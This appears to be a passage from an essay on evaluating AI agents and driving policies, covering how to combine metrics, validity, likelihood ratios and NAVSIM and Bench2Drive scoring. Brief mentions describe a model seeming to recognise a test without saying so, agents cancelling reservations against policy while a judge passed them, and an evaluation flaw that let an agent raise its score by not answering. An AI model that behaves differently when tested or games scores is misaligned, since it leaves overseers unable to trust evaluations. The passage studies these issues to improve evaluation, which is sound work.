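If three metrics each mislead 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three mislead at once 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Schupbach objects that scientists' methods often share possible sources of error, as Brown's experiments did, so this formula does not explain why combining them helps.

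Shared errors also weaken the case for combining metrics. Suppose a flaw in the data makes all three metrics misleading 10% of the time. If each metric is still misleading 20% of the time overall, and their other errors are independent, all three will be misleading together about 10.1% of the time, roughly 13 times the 0.8% expected if all their errors were independent.

Such flaws are easy to introduce. If a teacher drives too close to other cars, a policy that copies this will have a low action error and stay close to the teacher's path. It can also have a normalised performance of 1 if the reward doesn't penalise tailgating. A simulator that makes braking too easy can distort both return and collision counts. Testing an agent on its teacher's random seeds can make every score from those episodes too favourable.

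*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* examines the principle that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. It proves that the principle can fail even when "varied" means that the sources' reliabilities are independent, and concludes that the principle is at best a rule of thumb.

A long list of metrics also gives researchers more opportunity to report only the favourable ones. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a researcher compares them on independent metrics, each with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one apparent difference is 14% with three metrics and 51% with 14. Choosing the main metrics before testing and reporting every result both reduce this risk.

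Premise 3 therefore holds only when the chosen metrics separate the rival explanations and do not share the same errors.

### What agreement between metrics proves

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every psychological test as a combination of a trait and a method, because its score reflects both what the test is meant to measure and how it does so. Agreement between very similar methods shows *reliability*, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of *validity*, meaning that the tests measure the intended trait. They regard reliability and validity as ends of a continuum, since methods can be more or less independent.

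A test can be reliable without being valid. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes in which language-model agents handled airline and retail customers' requests. Im scored each episode by comparing the final database with the correct one, and by having a language model judge the transcript. When the judge scored the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database comparison in only 56.2% of episodes.

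Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which an agent changed data against the company's policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11. The judge and the database comparison both produce behaviour metrics, so two metrics of the same kind can disagree badly.

Campbell and Fiske also require evidence that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits. They discuss a 1937 study that measured animals' drives with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger measured with the wheel had a correlation of 0.48 with hunger measured with the box, but 0.87 with thirst measured with the wheel. The wheel scores evidently depended heavily on something other than the particular drive.

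The same reasoning can apply to driving policies. Suppose an evaluator measures two abilities, stopping at red lights and keeping in lane, by prediction error on recordings and by infractions in closed-loop driving. Campbell and Fiske's four criteria would then require that, across many policies:

- red-light error has a clear correlation with red-light infractions
- this correlation is stronger than the one between red-light error and lane infractions
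- it is also stronger than the one between red-light error and lane error
- different abilities are related in much the same pattern whichever method the evaluator uses

Meeting the first criterion provides *convergent* evidence, and meeting the others provides *discriminant* evidence. Without discriminant evidence, the correlation may show only that some policies are better than others at everything. The driving correlations discussed earlier are mostly convergent evidence, because they compare overall error with overall performance. In Cowling's robot experiment, the amount of training data alone could explain why error and success were correlated within each family of policies.

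*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it examined whether two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when they were meant to measure the same concept or when they used the same scoring format. Both were associated with more similar rankings, but the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the paper divided formats only into scoring by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

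They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and it has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. These benchmarks test single answers rather than agents, and the discriminant results do not correct for general ability. Even so, the format effect is a reason not to treat agreement between similarly scored metrics as independent confirmation.

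### Patterns of agreement and disagreement

The table gives real cases of the ways the three kinds of metric can agree or disagree. A dash means the comparison does not include that kind.

| Model-level | Behaviour | Domain | Real case | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | – | Waymo's larger models predicted traffic better and failed fewer simulated scenes | Whether the link holds between models of similar size |
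| Poor | Poor | – | A driving model that ignored camera images strayed far from recorded paths and completed 1% of scenes | Whether it is worth testing further |
| Good | Poor | Poor | A driving model with an ordinary average error crashed on every trip | The moments just before the crashes |
| Good | Poor | – | The robot policy with the lowest action error usually left the arm at rest | Situations that the recordings leave out |
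| Worse | Better | – | A narrower taxi-route network had a slightly worse map but handled detours better | Other abilities the task requires |
| Concerning | Good | – | Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it had recognised a test, but its transcripts did not | Behaviour in tests that are harder to recognise |
| – | Good | Poor | About half of the code changes that passed tests were not good enough to merge | Requirements that the tests leave out |
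| – | Poor | Good | A robot arm that never touched the bowl scored best on a safety rule about contact | Whether inactivity earns a good score |

A disagreement does not show which metric is wrong, or whether either is. The code changes passed their tests but fell short of the maintainers' standards, and both results were correct. Treating the gap as measurement error and averaging the two scores would hide the most useful finding, that the tests do not cover everything a maintainer requires.

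### Premise 4: a sound conclusion needs all three

All three kinds could be useful without each being necessary. Gavenski and colleagues themselves rank model metrics lowest. They write that behaviour and domain metrics represent an agent's quality more accurately, and that accuracy and error rate do not convey useful information about its performance in a task. It would therefore be odd to reject every conclusion that lacks evidence from model metrics.

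Some negative conclusions need only one metric. If a delivery robot repeatedly hits pedestrians in a fair test, it is unfit for use whatever its validation loss. Model-level evidence could help engineers find out why it hits them.

Positive conclusions can also rest on simple evidence. Im wrote a rule that compares whether a task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one. It flagged all 11 forbidden changes without examining a model's internals or using a language model. A stronger judge passed six of them. When Im gave that judge the company's policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. However, the rule relies on the benchmark specifying in advance whether a change is appropriate, and most live services lack that information.

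Model-level metrics are most useful for predicting behaviour in conditions that are difficult to test. Li and colleagues examined their networks' *attention*, which determines how much each position in the input contributes to a calculation. In some networks, attention separated the places where too many brackets had closed from the rest of the string. Networks that showed this pattern on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Held-out accuracy could not have predicted which networks would do so, because it was almost the same for all of them.

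The researchers then replaced the patterns with uniform attention. Networks with one version of the pattern became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with another version became better at it. The second version predicted the rule even while interfering with it. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing only those strings would have given little indication of how much the patterns mattered elsewhere.

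The internal causes of a model's behaviour can also be useful for predicting it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses the features that cause a model's answers on familiar inputs to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar ones will be correct. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that these features predict errors better than features that do not affect the answer.

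These methods still depend on behavioural tests. Li and colleagues had to run hundreds of networks on unfamiliar strings to show that an attention pattern predicts a rule. An evaluator with one new robot policy rarely has a large set of similar policies to learn from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for treating the study of internals as evaluation in its own right, but acknowledges that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for current methods.

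The argument therefore supports using more than one kind of metric when a good score has several plausible explanations, and using model-level metrics when they can distinguish between explanations that feasible behavioural tests cannot. It does not show that every conclusion needs all three kinds.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A more defensible conclusion is that the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Yu and colleagues use the term *claim/evidence mismatch* for papers that claim more about a world model than their tests can support. If the model is meant to generate video, realistic images may be good evidence. If engineers will use it to compare robot policies, it has to rank those policies correctly. If they will train a policy inside it, they also need to know whether the policy can exploit the model's mistakes.

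The same approach works for claims about a learned policy:

| Claim | Evidence required | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from its data | A prediction metric on held-out data, compared with a simple baseline | Low training loss |
| It does this task here | Behaviour metrics from enough rollouts in the stated conditions, with domain metrics for the results users care about | Low validation loss, or a few successful trials |
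| It will do the task elsewhere | Behaviour and domain metrics from a sample of the new conditions, supported by internal evidence where it has predicted similar policies' behaviour | A high success rate in the original conditions |
| It does the task for the right reason | A perturbation test that separates the possible reasons, or an intervention on the relevant internal activity | A high return, an accurate probe or a plausible saliency map |

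*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes several types of validity that help to check such evidence. A test has *content validity* if it covers every relevant aspect of what it is meant to measure, so a claim that a car can drive in a city needs tests with cyclists and roadworks as well as clear roads. Findings have *external validity* if they carry over to other settings, which matters most for a claim about performance elsewhere. A measure has *criterion validity* if it correlates with an established standard.

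An evaluator can sometimes replace evidence that is hard to collect with a metric that is easier to measure and has good criterion validity. For instance, a company might use prediction error to screen new versions of a driving policy if that error has reliably predicted closed-loop results for earlier versions. The company should repeat the comparison when the design changes. Guan and colleagues conclude that displacement error alone provides limited evidence of safe driving, so an evaluator would need to show that it predicts closed-loop results before using it in their place.

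The claim about the right reason comes closest to requiring internal evidence, but whether it does depends on what "reason" means. Moving the coin was enough to show what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. An evaluator may have to examine how an agent works to find out whether it plans ahead or looks up stored answers like Block's machine.

The amount of evidence needed should also depend on the consequences of a mistake. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy threshold and asks assessors to consider how severe errors would be, who would suffer from them, whether anyone could reverse them, and what alternatives exist. A 95% success rate may be ample for a robot that sorts laundry, because its owner can move misplaced clothes. The same rate would be unacceptable for a robot that gives patients their medicines, and the evaluator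 would need to know what happens in the other 5% of cases.

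## Rules for weighing and combining the metrics

An evaluator with several scores for one agent has to decide how much weight to give each. Weight can mean a metric's *importance*, which is how much its result matters to the people the agent affects, or its *evidential strength*, which is how much the result should change the evaluator's beliefs about the agent.

Collisions are highly important, but a short test without any is weak evidence that a car is safe. If n independent trials produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below

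1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, calculates that after 12 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, and that lowering this limit to 1% requires 299 trials without a failure.

Users, regulators and developers can reasonably disagree about importance because it depends on values. Evaluators can estimate evidential strength, which depends on facts, by running a test on agents whose quality they already know.

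### Likelihood ratios

The usual measure of evidential strength is the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(result | the agent is competent) / P(result | it is not)

The evaluator multiplies the odds that the agent is competent by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that an agent can navigate mazes. The main alternative is that it replays memorised routes. On the training mazes, a real navigator would succeed 95% of the time, and so would a replay policy. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so success there should leave the odds at 1 to 1.

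The evaluator then asks the agent to solve at least eight of ten unfamiliar mazes. If 90% of real navigators and 5% of replay policies would pass, the latter by luck, the ratio for a pass is 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the probability of competence from 50% to 95%. The ratio for a failure is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 10%. These invented figures show why one test on unfamiliar mazes can be more informative than any number of tests on familiar ones.

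The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. If the rival were an agent that moves at random, success on the training mazes would be strong evidence. When there are several rivals, the denominator is the average probability of the result under each of them, weighted by how plausible each one is. An evaluator therefore has to name the rivals before judging how informative a test is.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving policy's camera images with stored memories of earlier drives through the same place. The altered policy had information about the road layout and the car's own motion, but none about the current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, the open-loop test of four-second paths, compared with 93.7 for the original policy with cameras. Several published methods that use cameras score below 91.

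A NAVSIM score of 91 is therefore very weak evidence that a policy reacts to traffic. Löwens and colleagues explain that the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver was already braking. The policy without cameras also drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was usually dense, and this caution prevents most collisions over four seconds.

Other tests separated the two policies much better. In the closed-loop Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill, the policy without cameras scored 34.7 and the original 61.0. On RealEngine, a third benchmark that reuses some NAVSIM scenes, the policy without cameras scored slightly higher than the original in the open-loop test (87.1 against 86.6) but much lower when the researchers inserted extra road users (28.1 against 53.8). These scores are not probabilities, so they do not give a likelihood ratio directly,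 but they indicate which tests are likely to have a high one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

For two results, A and B, the combined ratio is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

Multiplying the two separate ratios, as many evaluators would, is correct only if the results are independent among competent agents and also among incompetent ones.

Suppose 90% of competent agents and 15% of incompetent agents pass each of two tests. A pass on either test then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the tests are independent, passing both has a ratio of 36, which raises the probability that an agent is competent from 50% to 97%. But suppose the tests are similar, so that among agents that pass the first, 95% of the competent ones and 80% of the incompetent ones also pass the second. The second test then contributes a ratio of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the combined ratio is about 7 and the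 probability is 88%. Treating these similar tests as independent would put the chance that the agent is incompetent at 3% instead of 12%.

NAVSIM's checks for collisions and for time to collision overlap, because a path that hits another car has usually come too close to it first. Before adding a metric, an evaluator can ask how often a bad agent that passes the existing tests would also pass the new one. If it nearly always would, the new metric adds almost nothing.

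### Weighted sums

Likelihood ratios help an evaluator decide what to believe about an agent. To rank agents, evaluators usually combine scores by importance, and the simplest rule is a weighted sum:

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each m is a metric on a common scale, and the weights w add up to 1.

Two driving methods illustrate how much depends on the weights. *SafeDrive* (2026) and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) report these average results on NAVSIM for the methods they are named after:

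| Part of the NAVSIM score | SafeDrive | SparseDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Comfort (C) | 100 | 99.9 |
| Progress (EP) | 84.3 | 88.6 |

With equal weights, SparseDriveV2 leads SafeDrive by 96.1 to 96.0. Doubling the weight on collisions puts SafeDrive ahead by 96.6 to 96.5. Both sets of weights are easy to defend, so neither system should be chosen over the other because of a lead this small.

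A weighted sum also lets good results make up for bad ones. With equal weights, a car that crashed in every scene could still score 60 points for comfort, progress and staying on the road.

### Gates and the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM avoids this by using gates. Its main score, PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

If the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, NC or DAC can fall to 0, which makes the score for that scene 0 however comfortable the ride was.

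Applying the PDMS formula to the published averages in the table does not give the published scores. SafeDrive's averages give 90.9, but its reported score is 91.6. SparseDriveV2's averages give 90.3, but its reported score is 92.0. The calculation from averages therefore puts SafeDrive ahead, although SparseDriveV2 has the higher reported score.

Applying NAVSIM's scoring formula to a car's average sub-scores can give a different result from its reported score, because NAVSIM calculates the score separately for each of its 12,146 test scenes and then averages the results, as *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. Suppose a car fails both the collision and the time-to-collision checks in one scene out of 100 and is otherwise perfect. It scores 0 in that scene and 100 in the rest, for an average of 99. Applying the formula to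 the averages gives 0.99 × (5 × 0.99 + 7)/12 = 0.986, or 98.6 out of 100, because this deducts points for the same bad scene twice. The human drivers in NAVSIM's recordings never fail a gate such as the collision check, so their averages reproduce the reported score of 94.8.

The second version of NAVSIM has an extended score with two more gates, driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC):

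EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC both measure comfort. The rules also do not penalize a policy for a fault that the human driver committed in the same scene. The original scoring code did not apply this exception properly, and fixing the code raised SparseDriveV2's score from 86.7 to 90.1.

SafeDrive reports its extended score of 87.5 beside other methods' scores from the original code, so its own score probably came from that code too. If so, SafeDrive leads 87.5 to 86.7 on the original version, and a reader who compares its 87.5 with the corrected 90.1 will get the order wrong.

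### Driving Score and the advantage of stopping early

Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction, then averages over routes:

DS = (1/n) Σᵢ RCᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

According to Wang and colleagues, the penalty factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives half the route without a fault and then stops scores 50.

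Many people would agree with that order, since a stranded passenger is usually better off than an injured one. On long routes, though, multiplying penalties can reward a car for giving up. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, modelled a car that commits infractions at a steady rate. If its penalties multiply to I per kilometre on a route of L kilometres, its expected score after completing a fraction x of the route is

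100 · x · I^(xL)

The expected Driving Score is highest when the model stops after a fraction x = −1/(L ln I) of the route, where L is the route's length in kilometres and I is the factor that infractions multiply the score by per kilometre. For the paper's own model, with I = 0.43 and routes of about 10.3 kilometres, the best stopping point was 11.5% of the way along. Stopping early raised its Driving Score from 0.96 to 5.10 without improving its driving, even though it completed 11% of the average route instead of 69%.

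Zimmerlin and colleagues propose 100 · x · I instead, so that the penalty depends on how often infractions occur rather than on their total number. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports this normalised score on long routes and the official score on Bench2Drive, where routes are only about 150 metres long.

CARLA later changed the penalty in its own leaderboard. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that the purpose was to encourage cars to finish their routes. The new penalty is

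P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × number of infractions of type j)

*Safety2Drive* (2025) gives coefficients of 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. The full route with one of each now scores 100/2.1, or 47.6, still below the clean half route. However, a car that commits infractions at a steady rate now always raises its score by driving farther, because the score, 100x/(1 + kx), rises with x, the fraction of the route completed.

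Success rate is a stricter gate, since any infraction turns the whole route into a failure, but it treats minor and serious faults alike. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by having them drive among copies of themselves, with or without 30 minutes of human driving as a guide. Tested among recorded human traffic, the two kinds of policy completed 96.8% and 96.7% of scenes without a collision or leaving the road. The guided policies caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for the others, but left the road more often (1.4% against 0.6%). The success rate does not show this difference, which would matter to most passengers.

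### Strict priority, Pareto comparison and voting

Under *strict priority*, the evaluator compares agents on the most important metric and looks at the next one only if they tie. Exact ties are rare, so the first metric usually decides the ranking. If that metric is collisions, an agent that stays parked ranks above almost every agent that drives. A fixed threshold works better. For example, the evaluator might reject any agent with more than one collision per 1,000 routes and rank the rest by progress.

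A *Pareto* comparison needs no weights. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Neither SafeDrive nor SparseDriveV2 dominates the other, because SafeDrive is ahead on four parts of the NAVSIM score and behind on progress. This is the usual outcome with many metrics, so a Pareto comparison often removes a few dominated agents and leaves the rest unranked.

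*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) suggests treating each task or metric as a voter that ranks the agents, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. Because the rule uses only the order of the agents, metrics in different units, such as seconds and collisions, don't need a common scale.

Voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose three metrics rank three agents in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Agent A beats each of the others on three of the five metrics, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. The *Borda count* gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 7 points, while A has 6 and C has 2.

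Rankings also discard the size of each difference. If each of the five parts of the NAVSIM score gets one vote, SafeDrive beats SparseDriveV2 by four to one, and its lead of 0.1 in comfort counts as much as its deficit of 4.3 in progress. Near-duplicate metrics get too much weight, because three measures of path length would get three votes. Rankings can also depend on the choice of task. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment by Voelcker and colleagues (2024) in which standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task.

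The rules give conflicting answers about the same two methods:

| Rule | SafeDrive | SparseDriveV2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 96.0 | 96.1 | SparseDriveV2 |
| Double weight on collisions | 96.6 | 96.5 | SafeDrive |
| PDMS formula applied to averages (incorrect) | 90.9 | 90.3 | SafeDrive |
| PDMS as published | 91.6 | 92.0 | SparseDriveV2 |
| Strict priority for collisions | 99.5 | 98.5 | SafeDrive |
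| Pareto comparison | – | – | Neither |
| Majority of metrics | 4 votes | 1 vote | SafeDrive |
| Driving Score in Bench2Drive | 66.77 | 89.15 | SparseDriveV2 |

### Why the safest method fell in the closed-loop ranking

SafeDrive is the safest on NAVSIM of the eight methods compared earlier. It ranks third on PDMS but fifth on Driving Score, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to slow, cautious driving.

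The explanation is plausible, but the NAVSIM results only partly support it. SafeDrive makes less progress than SparseDriveV2, but more (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both have higher Driving Scores than SafeDrive. The comparison also used Bench2Drive's usual rules, which record slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Slowness could therefore have lowered SafeDrive's score only indirectly, for instance by leaving routes unfinished. Counting the routes that timed out would test this directly.

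SafeDrive does better than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on all five parts of the NAVSIM score. Any rule that rewards better results on each part must rank it above them, so no choice of weights or gates could have predicted the closed-loop order. Predicting that order requires information from another test.

The same data are too few to show which formula is best. Wang and colleagues found that NC × DAC × EP has the same rank correlation with Driving Score as the full PDMS, and so does the sum of DAC and EP.

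### Leaving the scores separate

An evaluator can also publish the metrics as a profile without combining them. *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) compares learning algorithms this way on exploration, robustness and long-term consequences. One exploration metric is how far an algorithm's policy moves through the space of possible policies before reaching the best one. Nkhumise assesses long-term consequences by measuring total reward and observing how the trained agent behaves.

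A profile keeps information that a single score loses, such as SafeDrive's trade of progress for safety. But someone who sees the profile before choosing an agent can pick whichever priorities favour the agent they prefer. Writing down the decision rule before the test prevents this.

### The Sim Agents score for realistic traffic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) scores simulated road users with a weighted sum. It defines a realistic model as one that matches the range of behaviour in real traffic. For each recorded scene, a model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring program builds a histogram of each feature, such as speed, across the 32 versions and calculates the probability of the recorded behaviour under that histogram. A model that generates varied futures tends to score better than one that repeats its most likely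 prediction.

The original score averaged nine features, with double weight for collisions and for leaving the road. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the 2025 weights as 0.25 each for collisions and leaving the road, 0.10 each for distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and 0.05 each for six other features. The organisers revise the metrics every year, so scores from different years are not comparable.

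Unlike PDMS, this score can be recomputed from published averages because it doesn't multiply features together. For SMART-R1, the paper's own model, the weighted sum of the ten averages equals the reported score of 0.7858.

The score measures resemblance to recorded traffic, not safety. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of a hypothetical model that behaves exactly like the recorded drivers but never collides or leaves the road. It would score 0.72, while one that reproduced the recorded collisions would score 0.82. Some of those collisions are probably labelling errors, in which case a model scores higher for copying mistakes in the data.

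Researchers also train directly on the score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), which uses it as the reward for fine-tuning a traffic model. In the 2025 comparison of eight leading entries, RLFTSim has the highest collision score but comes fourth overall. The eight overall scores range only from 0.7814 to 0.7858, so different weights could easily change the ranking.

### Testing the metrics on policies of known quality

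Before trusting a set of metrics, an evaluator can test it on policies of known quality and check that the results match expectations. A useful test includes a policy that acts at random, one that does nothing, one that replays a recording, a scripted policy that does the task well, and scripted policies with one deliberate fault each. The evaluator should write down the expected ranking of these policies before running the test.

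Montali and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Random movement had a composite score of 0.155, continuing at constant velocity 0.287, the best 2023 entry 0.645, and a copy of the recorded future 0.722. The composite therefore ranks obviously bad policies below obviously good ones. Some features separate these policies much better than others. For collisions, random movement scored 0.000 and the recorded future 1.000, but for time to collision they scored 0.734 and 0.881. Without this comparison, a researcher might think a time-to-collision score of 0.75 was good.

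A policy that does nothing is worth including, even if nobody would deploy it, because static road users can reduce a collision rate to zero, as Montali and colleagues point out. NAVSIM passes an easy version of the panel test, since constant velocity scores 20.7 and a simple network that receives only the car's own motion and its navigation command scores 66.4. Only the much stronger memory-based policy exposed NAVSIM's weakness.

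In November 2026, Ahmadi Achachlouei published a panel test from banking, where validators check the models that decide who gets credit. The question was how to score an AI agent that helps them. The test used six versions of an invented credit model with five planted faults. An ordinary automatic workflow, with no language model, already reported three of the faults. Five scripted policies then took the agent's place:

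| Scripted policy | Cases correct | Faults found | Faults found beyond the workflow's | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates every case | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences flagged |
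| Accepts the developers' claims | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false claims accepted |

All four flawed policies scored the same on the two simple metrics, although each would cause a bank different problems. Both metrics also counted three faults in those policies' favour that the workflow had found without the policies. The last two columns separate all five policies.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then added a check to the workflow that detected a fourth fault. The score of the policy that repeats the workflow's report rose to 5 of 6 cases and 4 of 5 faults, although the policy had not changed. An evaluator using the simple metrics could have mistaken the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

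The same person wrote the policies and the rules for judging them, and the study did not test a language-model agent. It shows that the detailed metrics can detect these particular faults, but a real agent may have others. Earlier versions of the evaluation had a total of nine defects, even though they passed all their own checks. One defect left missing answers out of the calculation, so an agent could have improved its score by not responding.

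### A worked protocol for a delivery van

Suppose a company has trained a policy to drive a delivery van from camera images and wants to know whether it can handle ordinary traffic in one town, including in rain and darkness. From past experience, the company estimates a 20% chance that a new policy is competent. Before testing, it writes down the conditions, the pass marks and one gate that rejects any policy that causes a collision with a person. It also runs its metrics on a parked van, a replayed route and a policy without cameras. If any of these passes every metric, the company must change the tests before scoring the new policy.

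The next table lists the tests in order of the resources they need, starting with the least. The percentages are invented. Each one applies only to policies that passed the earlier steps, so the evaluator can multiply the ratios without counting the same evidence twice.

| Step | Competent policies that pass | Others that pass | LR of a pass | Chance of competence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
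| 1. Action error on held-out drives, against a baseline without cameras | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 2. Open-loop checks of proposed paths | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 29% |
| 3. Closed-loop simulation on 299 unfamiliar routes | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 70% |
| 4. Perturbation tests | 90% | 10% | 9 | 95% |
| 5. Road trial with a safety driver | 90% | 30% | 3 | 98% |

The first step takes minutes. A pass barely changes the estimated chance of competence, but a failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and lowers it to about 2%. The most likely cause of a failure is a fault in training, so the engineers should look for one before running anything else.

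At step 2, the company examines collisions, progress and the other parts of the score separately. If it finds a clear fault, such as driving onto the pavement, it sends the policy back for more training. If the policy scores about the same with its cameras covered, the test cannot show that the policy reacts to traffic, so the company should ignore the pass.

Step 3 is the first test in which the policy's mistakes can affect the rest of the route. A simulated collision with a person triggers the gate and ends the evaluation, whatever the other scores. If the policy completes all 299 routes without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the serious failure rate in the simulator is below 1% per route. At a rate of 1%, a van that drives 20 routes a day could still have a serious failure every five days on average, so the company needs far more simulated routes before it removes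 the safety driver. If the policy is safe but often fails to finish, the company might restrict it to quieter streets and evaluate it for those streets only.

In step 4, the engineers keep a light red and remove the cars ahead, put a pedestrian where none appeared in training, and move familiar landmarks. A policy that drives through the red light had probably been following other cars. Failing this step would reduce the chance that the policy is competent from 70% to 21%, despite the good results in step 3.

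Model-level evidence is most useful between steps 4 and 5. If the engineers can find a signal inside the network that tracks pedestrians, they can search recorded drives for conditions in which it weakens, such as low sun, and simulate more of those conditions. New failures in these simulations would invalidate the 95% estimate. If the engineers find no such signal, the estimate should not change.

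The road trial tests the simulator as well as the van. The company compares delivery times, interventions by the safety driver and near misses with the simulation's predictions. If the van brakes late in real rain but not in simulated rain, the engineers can no longer rely on the earlier results for wet roads and must correct the simulator and repeat steps 3 and 4.
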